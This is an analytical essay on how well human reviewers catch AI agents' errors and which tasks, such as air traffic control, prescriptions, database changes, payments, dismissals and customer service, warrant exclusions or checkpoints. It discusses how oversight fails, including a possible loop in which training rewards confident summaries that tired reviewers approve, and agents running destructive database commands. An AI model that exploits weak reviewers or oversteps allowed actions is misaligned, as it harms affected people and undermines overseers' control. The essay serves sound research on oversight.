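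In 65 of the 71 tasks, these participants did some checking beyond the required minimum, but often it could not have revealed the defect. For example, one program for totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant.

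A clearer display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using a web-browsing agent. When the task was to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve people, the display helped them find errors faster but barely changed their accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

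The detection rate for serious errors may also be lower than the average. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about ways that agents fail. The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. This is a reason to measure d separately for serious errors, although the study reports users' opinions rather than measured detection rates.

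### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence in medicine, including an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

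The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than usual. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real products. This could make the effect look larger or smaller than it is in a clinic, because frequent errors do more damage in total but also give radiologists more reason to be suspicious.

A system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it.

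Even reviewers trained in AI can be misled by its errors. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians caught about three-quarters of a computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They may have caught these errors because they could read the heart tracing themselves.

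Reviewers can also do harm by overruling an agent that is right. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians must often have rejected its good advice or failed to get it. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a million actions, and a reviewer corrects 90 of them but wrongly changes 1 in every 10,000 correct actions. The reviewer adds about 100 errors, raising the total to about 110. Letting reviewers block an action or send it back is often safer than letting them replace it, because a wrongly blocked action usually causes only a delay.

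### Two people checking the same thing

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized trial from 2026, tested this with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who gave medicines in simulations containing planted errors. A nurse checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and two nurses checking separately caught 77.7%. The second nurse therefore caught about a third of the errors that one nurse would have missed, compared with about two-thirds if the nurses had missed errors independently. Double checking also added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

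Only experienced nurses benefited from checking in pairs. They caught 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs, while nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs. The researchers found evidence of *social loafing*, in which people try less hard when they share a task. Nurses early in their careers caught more errors when they checked alone than when they knew a colleague would check after them.

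In practice, the second check is rarely independent. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses that required an independent double check, but saw an independent check for only 36. In most other cases, one nurse told the other what to expect. Doses that two nurses had checked contained errors about as often as those without a full double check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors in simulated emergencies that nurses could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

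A human reviewer usually sees the agent's proposed action first and then looks for a reason to object, like a nurse who checks a dose after a colleague has announced it. Adding another reviewer who sees the same screen is therefore unlikely to cut the remaining errors tenfold.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

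Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases as a single set. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than in this review, where half the cases had cancer.

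Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of a more accurate agent's errors. In the laboratory experiment, cutting the frequency of targets from 10% to 1% reduced missed targets from 16 to 3 per thousand trials, about a fivefold reduction even though targets became ten times rarer. The more accurate agent is still safer, but an operator who assumes that d stays constant will overestimate the improvement. If an agent errs once in 10,000 actions, its errors are a hundred times rarer than the rarest targets in that experiment, so reviewers may miss an even larger share than the 30% missed there.

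Reviewers miss errors partly because people relax when a machine seems reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. But people also rely on diagnostic systems less than the systems' accuracy warrants, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*. A reviewer can therefore reject too much good advice and still miss the rare dangerous error.

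### How supervisors lose their skills

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes its own supervision harder. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask those people to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. But operators who rarely do the work lose the skills they need for both. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned to run them by hand, an experience their successors might never get. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get so little practice.

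Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents. A reviewer has to follow many fast steps and understand each one well enough to judge it, but someone who lets the agent do the work gets less practice at making those judgments. The paper also warns of a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers may approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and if developers treat approval as a sign of success, training may produce more such summaries. This could happen without any agent trying to deceive its reviewer. The paper argues from earlier research and doesn't report an experiment.

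The most direct evidence of skill loss in medicine comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies at four Polish centers, which Sánchez describes. The 19 doctors were looking for adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer. In the three months before the centers introduced AI that flags suspicious tissue, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

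The trial was not randomized, so doctors may have used AI on different kinds of patients, or something else may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. But if a reviewer of agents lost about a fifth of their ability to detect errors, as these doctors seem to have, a detection rate of 90% would fall to about 71%, and nearly three times as many errors would get through.

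AI can still help patients overall. In one randomized trial, it raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Skill loss matters most when the system fails and a person has to notice or take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis that found this trade-off more generally, with greater automation improving routine performance but making people perform worse when they had to take over.

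### Ways to improve review

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers take breaks before they tire and regularly rotate into doing the underlying work themselves. Both ideas are sensible, but the paper gives no trial results for them. Anthropic's experiment suggests that breaks alone would not be enough. Even if rest had fully restored the testers' attention, they would still have refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Doing the work unaided might preserve skills better, though it would use up some of the time the agent saves.

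Operators can also plant known errors among an agent's actions, which may keep reviewers alert, with a safeguard that stops the errors from taking effect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that the effect of a visible failure fades quickly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods for reducing misses, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen.

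Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring d. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 82% to 95%. But the planted errors must resemble real ones and not make errors noticeably more common. Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 actions a day and sees a real error every ten days. Planting one error a day would make errors eleven times as common, and the measured rate would probably be too high. Planting one every ten days would only double the frequency, but testing one reviewer 100 times would then take 1,000 days. With 50 similar reviewers, the operator could run 100 tests in 20 days.

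Reviewers could also record their own answer before they see the agent's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays before receiving AI feedback. Wrong feedback then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. The losses are much smaller than those in Dratsch's experiment, but the tasks and readers were different, so answering first may not be the reason. Reviewers who answer first also have to do the work that the agent was supposed to save, so this approach makes most sense for a small number of serious decisions.

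Operators may also catch more errors by having people review fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a tired person can be less safe than sending only a few. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them wrong. A reviewer who sees all 500 and catches 5% of the errors stops one error every two days. If software instead selects 50 actions that include eight of the errors, a reviewer who catches half of those errors stops four a day.

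The strongest evidence for concentrating reviewers' attention on the riskiest cases comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, while the other group had the usual two readings. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. The AI also marked suspicious areas, which probably explains some of the improvement. A person still read every mammogram.

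Reducing checks can lead to more errors if the wrong things are selected for checking. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborns. Units that double-checked only high-risk medicines during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked all medicines. The errors were self-reported, and the 95% interval is wide, at 2 to 19. Units that reported more errors may differ in other ways, such as being busier or more honest about reporting.

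Selection also affects how much work people must review. Wang and colleagues cite two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An operator who compared only the systems' accuracy would miss this difference.

### When a checkpoint deserves credit

If a checkpoint catches a fraction d of errors, a safety case can count it as reducing errors by a factor of 1/(1 − d). The table shows this factor for some of the measured detection rates.

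| Task | Errors caught | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a dangerous command | 14% | 1.2-fold |
| Classifying mammograms despite wrong advice | 20–46% | 1.2- to 1.8-fold |
| Fixing a hidden defect in an agent's code | 39% | 1.7-fold |
| Checking medicines alone | 66% | 3-fold |
| Rejecting a wrong heart diagnosis | 75% | 4-fold |
| Checking medicines separately in pairs | 78% | 4.5-fold |

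None of these reaches the tenfold reduction that a 90% detection rate would give. Some of the tasks were deliberately difficult, and a well-designed checkpoint for one obvious kind of error could do much better. In the aviation simulator study, for example, the second pilot almost always took over successfully. But an operator who claims a 90% detection rate should have to demonstrate it.

The measurement should use the kinds of error that matter, at a realistic frequency and workload, and the operator should repeat it when the agent changes. If nobody has measured d, a cautious safety case should be based on whether the agent would be safe enough if the reviewer approved everything.

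Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on their working conditions. A pharmacist has a real chance of stopping an agent's mistake if they can check the prescription against the patient's record, have time to do it and can refuse without penalty. If the pharmacist has 20 seconds, sees only the agent's summary and must meet a quota, the review mainly gives the operator someone to blame when a prescription is wrong.

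In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies can legitimize flawed systems. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say, and then hold that official responsible when the algorithm fails.

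The evidence supports Green's warning, but review is still useful, since nurses and clinicians catch many errors. His objection is strongest when a system would be unacceptable without a reviewer and nobody has tested whether the reviewer can catch its errors. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to accept the plan. Before any patient relied on an agent that prescribes medicines, this would mean testing both the agent and the pharmacists reviewing its work.

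## Which exclusions and checkpoints the evidence could justify, role by role

A regulator or employer deciding about a particular job can combine error rates, detection rates and stakes into one estimate. The serious harm to expect from an agent in a year is

n × p × s × h × (1 − d)

Here n is the number of actions, p is the highest error rate consistent with the agent's record, s is the share of errors that are serious, h is the harm each serious error does, and d is the share of serious errors that someone catches in time. Harm can be measured in deaths or dollars, or by counting serious errors, in which case h is 1.

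The decision-maker then compares this estimate with the same sum for the people who do the work now, and with L, the most harm that the company or the public will tolerate in a year. The highest error rate that stays within L is

p = L / (n × s × h × (1 − d))

Because p is an upper bound, an agent with a short record can fail the test even if it is very safe. It can pass later without improving, once it has done more supervised work. The human figures are uncertain too. In the American pharmacy study, for example, the true rate of important errors could have been as low as 1 in 2,800 prescriptions. An agent would need about 8,400 prescriptions without an important error to show that its rate is lower than that.

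If an agent causes less harm than people would but still more than L, excluding it increases harm unless the work can stop. The limit is therefore most useful for work that nobody did before, or where nobody has measured how often people err.

The test doesn't count the benefits of the work, so it is biased against an agent that prescribes where there is no doctor. Its result is the same whether errors come one at a time or all on the same day. It includes the harm an agent does by failing to act only if someone counts omissions as errors, and it doesn't account for a worker's right to be heard.

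The table applies the test to six kinds of work and splits prescriptions in two. The first row starts from a published number of flights. The other volumes, and all the limits behind the error rates, are assumptions that readers can replace with better ones. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Work | Actions a year | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
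| Instructions to aircraft | 340 million | 1 in 34,000 | 102,000 |
| Prescription renewals | 1 million | 1 in 5,000 (serious errors only) | 15,000 |
| New acne prescriptions | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Destructive database commands | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Invoice payments | 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Dismissals | 1,000 | 6 in 100 | 50 |
| Answers to customers | 10 million | 1 in 100 | 300 |

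### Tasks within an occupation

The rows describe tasks because most occupations mix work that needs very different treatment. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) measures this mixture with its Agent Delegability Index, published in October, which covers 18,796 task descriptions from an American database of occupations. A task is *partly delegable* if an agent can carry out substantial steps alone but a person still has to do or check something essential. It is *fully delegable* if a person only has to assign it and accept the result. When tasks are weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2% of the world's task time is at least partly delegable and 2.5% is fully delegable.

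All the work of contact centre salespeople and database administrators is at least partly delegable, but 43.1% of the salespeople's work is fully delegable, compared with 6.4% of the administrators'.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had two of Anthropic's models rate each task and used the lower rating when the models disagreed. The results depend heavily on the choice of model, since one alone would have put the world figure at 35.3% and the other at 51.4%. They also depend on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions described the first model as a coding agent with tools, it rated 56.8% of a sample of tasks as at least partly delegable, up from 37.6%.

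A group led by a co-author also rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers, and chose the same level as the models for 71% of them. The group considered 50 tasks fully delegable, but the models' combined rating put 42 of those one level lower. The disagreement that matters for designing checkpoints was also the main one: whether a person still needs to check the result.

The index also measures feasibility, not safety. A task counts as fully delegable if an agent can complete it to a standard a competent worker would accept, and the rating doesn't include how often the agent fails or how much harm a failure would do. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño record accountability separately, as a barrier that exists when law, licensing or liability requires a person to do the task or sign for it. The models flagged this barrier for 44.8% of professionals' work and 10.8% of clerical work. The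 index can help an employer divide a role into tasks, but the employer still needs to estimate the potential harm for each task.

### Separating air traffic

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots when to turn, climb, descend or wait. The FAA (2026) counted more than 17 million flights in 2025. If each flight needs 20 instructions, controllers give about 340 million a year. Suppose 1 wrong instruction in 1,000 would cause a collision if nothing prevented it, and pilots and onboard warning systems prevent 99% of those collisions. If the public tolerates one collision in ten years, AI agents doing this job could get at most 1 instruction in 34,000 wrong. If pilots and warning systems prevented none of the collisions, the limit would be 1 in 3.4 million.

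The assumed limit of one collision in ten years would be one in 170 million flights at the American volume, which is strict compared with the overall accident record. ICAO counted 25 accidents to larger airliners on scheduled commercial flights in its European region in 2025, or 2.70 per million departures. One was fatal, a rate of about one in 9 million departures. But the European figures cover accidents from every cause, and controllers' mistakes can account for only part of them.

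A regulator could compare agents with people without waiting for collisions, by counting how often aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Switzerland's civil aviation office, FOCA, tracks these infringements. Reports per 10,000 flights rose by 25% in 2024, even excluding a newly added category, although average severity fell.

An agent could easily accumulate enough trials by proposing instructions in parallel with real controllers, without anyone following them. At 20 instructions per flight, 102,000 instructions would take about 5,100 flights, less than a tenth of the 56,676 that the FAA handled on its busiest day of 2025. Testing against the limit of 1 in 3.4 million would take about nine such days. Judging the proposals would be hard, because several different instructions can be equally safe and nobody sees what would have happened if a pilot had followed the agent's.

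The agents tested so far are not close to this standard. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, put two agents through an adapted version of the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS, a British air traffic service. Neither agent was a language model. Hawk followed rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searched for the best set of routes. Each handled three simulated half-hour exercises while instructors watched.

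Both agents always kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, but both failed on safety. The course teaches controllers to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. The assessor's comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in this way. After its developers revised it, Hawk passed controlling, planning and coordination in August 2025 but failed on safety again.

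Three exercises without a loss of separation are very weak evidence that an agent is safe, because an agent that lost separation in 60% of exercises would still have about a 6% chance of completing three without one. The instructors learned more from the same 90 minutes by looking for unsafe technique, which is much more common than a loss of separation. Examiners of other agents could do the same.

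*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models as the controller for one recorded sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay. Another model graded a selection of their replies from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 for brevity and for handling the aircraft's callsign, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. A human expert who regraded 180 replies scored correctness almost a point higher than the grading model had, but still gave it the lowest score of any criterion.

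The models had no radar picture or live traffic data, which made the test harder, and more capable models have come out since. But wrong replies that sound right are a particular danger in air traffic control, because pilots may be less likely to question them. The models' mistakes also led to further mistakes. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handover to another airport's controllers. It got the handover right once the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's. Ghazanfari and colleagues advise keeping current language models out of control decisions, though the models could draft routine messages or help train controllers.

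American policy is similar. In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract for new software and AI, according to Nextgov's *FAA awards software and AI contract* (2026). The Air Current's *FAA awards key $875 million air traffic management contract* describes the main system, SMART, as an analytical tool meant to reduce delays. The FAA planned to start validating it in fall 2026 and fully deploy it by the end of 2028. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that officials have said it will help controllers and not replace them.

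Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace", with AI giving controllers information (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Virginia congressman Don Beyer had doubts about an AI tool for airports around Washington, but said in October that talking to the head of the FAA had eased some of them (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Statements like these are policy, which the FAA could change, rather than a legal ban.

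Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, leaves more room for automation. The second-highest of the four levels in its scheme allows a system to make automatic decisions or take actions under human oversight (EASA, 2026). EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and wants the person's role to be realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. According to its consultation page, the proposed rules should maintain the current level of safety, which is closer to a comparison with today's system than to a new failure target. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Aviación al Día, would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

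The evidence supports excluding agents from giving instructions to aircraft for now, while letting them plan traffic flows. A bad plan mainly causes delays, as long as controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

### Renewing and issuing low-risk prescriptions

Suppose an agent renews a million prescriptions a year, the state tolerates serious harm to 100 patients a year, and pharmacists catch half of the serious errors. The agent can then make at most one serious error per 5,000 renewals. Utah's prescribing pilots now require 250 physician-approved renewals for each group of medicines before lighter review begins. An agent that made no serious errors in those 250 renewals could still have an error rate sixty times that limit.

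That gap is a reason to keep reviewing, but not necessarily to keep the agent out. If physicians check a random 5% of renewals, they should find the first serious error after the agent has made about 20 on average, or about 10 with a 10% sample. The agent's error rate affects only how long that takes. By choosing the sample size, the state can therefore decide roughly how much harm to risk before it discovers a problem, provided that the reviewers recognize serious errors and the errors don't come in batches. At a million renewals a year, a 5% sample would reach 15,000 checked cases in less than four months.

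Acne treatment needs less evidence. Suppose an agent issues 100,000 prescriptions a year from a short list of creams, 1 wrong choice in 100 causes lasting harm, and the state tolerates ten such cases a year. The agent may then choose wrongly in up to 1% of prescriptions, and reviewing a few hundred patients would be enough to show that it meets this limit if the review found no wrong choices. The maker of the system in Utah's acne pilot reports that clinicians disagree with it in roughly 4% of cases. At that rate, the system meets the limit only if at least three-quarters of the disagreements are between two acceptable treatments.

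A staged licence suits both kinds of work, with a separate count of renewals for each group of medicines. Someone who wants evidence of a very low failure rate first would hold back blood thinners until the agent had a clean record over 15,000 renewals of them, but would have little reason to hold back acne cream. Supporters of comparing the agent with people would want to know how often physicians renew prescriptions they should have stopped. Utah could find out by having reviewers judge a mix of physicians' and the agent's decisions without knowing which are which.

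### Changing production databases

A production database holds a company's live data, such as its customers' orders. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 commands a year that delete or overwrite data in such a database, and the company tolerates one unrecoverable loss per century. If every wrong command caused such a loss, the agents could get only one in 100,000 of these commands wrong. If the company has backups that the agents can't touch, and these restore the data 99 times out of 100, the agents could get one in 1,000 wrong.

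Backups help more here than any reviewer whose detection rate has been measured. Anthropic's automatic classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands, which would relax the limit about ninefold, while its human testers refused only 14%. But the backups have to work, and a company only knows they do if it regularly restores data from them.

The company could not confirm the stricter limit by watching its own agents, because they would take 300 years to issue the 300,000 destructive commands required. The looser limit requires 3,000 commands, which would take three years. Testing on copies of the database is much faster, but it is useful only if the copies reproduce the confusing situations in which agents make mistakes. A tidy test would probably not have included anything like the old file that misled Grigorev's agent.

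The accidents reported so far justify barring agents from deleting backups, which they almost never need to do. Other destructive commands on live data should have a checkpoint that lists what the command would remove. Agents can read data and work on copies freely. This should satisfy nearly everyone, including people who want strict proof, because agents can do most of the job without anyone relying on their accuracy.

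### Paying invoices

Suppose a company pays 100,000 invoices a year, averaging $2,000 each. It never recovers the money from 1 in 5 wrong payments, and it tolerates a loss of $20,000 a year. It could then accept 50 wrong payments a year from an agent, or 1 in 2,000. Showing that the agent stays within this limit takes 6,000 payments without an error. That is about three weeks of invoices, and staff could check the payments against the originals.

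The main danger is a single large error, which the average doesn't show. One wrong payment of $2 million would equal a hundred years of tolerated losses, and a three-week trial would not reveal how often that happens. A cap on each payment solves most of this problem. For example, the agent might pay up to $10,000 to suppliers already on file, while a person approves larger payments, new suppliers and changes of bank details. If the person checks 3% of invoices and each check takes five minutes, the work comes to 250 hours a year. The company also needs a daily cap on total payments, because one misread invoice format could affect hundreds of them.

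Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer authorizes a transfer in euros. The check applies whether a person or an agent orders the payment, but the customer can still go ahead after a warning, and businesses that send payments in batches can opt out. A company that lets an agent pay its invoices should keep the check on and make any warning stop the payment, since the agent might otherwise proceed despite the warning.

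Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's index suggests that much of the surrounding work is suitable for agents. It rates all the work of payroll clerks and accounting associates as at least partly delegable, with 16.1% of payroll clerks' work and 35.5% of accounting associates' work fully delegable. Their example is matching a bank statement to a company's accounts, which an agent with access to both can do from start to finish. Matching the records is also safer than making payments, because a mistake can be corrected before any money moves.

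It makes sense to let agents make payments below the cap without review and to require a checkpoint above it. The company that chooses the agent also bears most of the loss from a mistake, so regulators have less reason to intervene than they do in medicine. They have more reason when the payments are wages or benefits, because someone who isn't paid on time may miss a rent payment.

### Dismissing workers

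Testing an agent on dismissals requires someone to say which decisions were correct, and people often disagree about that. On the arithmetic alone, dismissals would be one of the easiest decisions to give to an agent. If an employer dismisses 1,000 people a year and its managers are wrong, as before, in 6 of every 100 cases, an agent would need only about 50 correct decisions to show that it was probably no worse.

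The index distinguishes paperwork from decisions. For personnel clerks, who keep staff records, 22.4% of the work is fully delegable. For managers, 81.8% of the work is at least partly delegable, but very little is fully delegable, and the models flagged a need for trust in about half of their work.

People who would allow any agent that makes fewer errors than managers, or would license it in stages, could accept an agent's decision if the worker had a good way to appeal it. An appeal alone would not satisfy people who believe a worker is entitled to a hearing from another person, however low the agent's error rate. California's SB 947 would not fully satisfy them because it doesn't require a hearing.

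This exclusion is practical because the volume is low. If each hearing takes two hours, 1,000 hearings take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. An employer with 1,000 dismissals a year can staff that, and the hearings would also catch some mistakes. An agent could still collect the records and point out inconsistencies, including ones that help the worker. The best case for exclusion here is therefore that the worker has a right the harm test leaves out, and that the burden on the employer is small compared with what the worker stands to lose.

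### Answering customers' questions

Suppose a company's agent answers 10 million questions a year, 1 in 10,000 of its wrong answers does serious harm, and the company tolerates ten such cases a year. The agent can then get 1 answer in 100 wrong. The volume is ten times that of the prescription renewals, but the acceptable error rate is much higher because most wrong answers only waste someone's time.

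If an agent gave 300 answers without a mistake, that would support an error rate below 1%, but an agent that is wrong once in 200 answers would have only about a 22% chance of doing so. A larger sample is fairer because it can allow some mistakes. If staff check 3,000 answers and find 15 mistakes, the error rate is probably below about 0.8%, so the agent passes the 1% limit.

Wrong answers to some questions are much more dangerous than others. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million questions concern a gas leak, a drug reaction or a deadline for an insurance claim, and 1 wrong answer in 10 does serious harm. To keep serious harm to ten cases a year, the agent could be wrong only once in 1,000 answers. The company could pass these questions to people, which at six minutes each would take about 10,000 hours a year, or five full-time jobs. It could also choose a model that rarely guesses, since customers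 are more likely to look elsewhere if the model says it doesn't know than if it gives a confident wrong answer.

An agent that can issue refunds or cancel policies as well as answer questions needs the same kinds of limits as one that pays invoices. Results in the index depend heavily on such details. Contact centre salespeople have one of the largest fully delegable shares, at 43.1%, compared with 5.0% for a residual group of client information workers.

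It is reasonable to let agents answer ordinary questions freely if people regularly check a sample of the answers and users can easily reach a person. Even someone who would keep agents out of dangerous roles until they had proved reliable has little reason to object, because this role isn't dangerous once urgent questions go elsewhere.

### Where the views agree and part

The five views agree on more of these cases than their supporters' arguments suggest. The case for stopping an agent from deleting backups doesn't depend on a theory of rights, and none of the five views would justify letting an agent direct aircraft on today's evidence. They differ mainly on cases where an agent might soon do better than people, or where error isn't the main objection.

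| Work | What the evidence supports now | Main disagreement | Finding that would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating aircraft | Exclusion from giving instructions | How much credit pilots and warning systems deserve | A large parallel trial in which experts judge the agent's instructions at least as safe as controllers' |
| Renewing prescriptions | Staged licence for each group of medicines | How much proof to require before wider use | Physicians' own rate of serious errors, measured in the same way |
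| Prescribing acne creams | Short staged licence | Whether agreement with clinicians is good enough evidence | Lasting harm that reviewers had missed |
| Changing databases | Checkpoint for destructive commands, exclusion from backups | Whether people or software should do the checking | A low error rate on realistic copies, or backups that fail to restore |
| Paying invoices | Free use below a cap, checkpoint above it | Where to set the cap | A batch of identical wrong payments |
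| Dismissing workers | Exclusion from the final decision | Whether greater accuracy could ever be enough | For some supporters of exclusion, nothing about error rates |
| Answering customers | Free use, with urgent questions passed to people | Which questions count as urgent | Serious harm from answers that seemed routine |

The assumed limits could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would change some results more than others. If every limit were ten times stricter, the company answering customers would need 3,000 correct answers instead of 300, which would take its agent a few hours. The company paying invoices would need about seven months of correct payments. A state that checked 5% of a million prescription renewals would need three years, during which the operator would probably replace the model. The database company would need 30 years of real commands, so it would have to rely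 on backups and tests.
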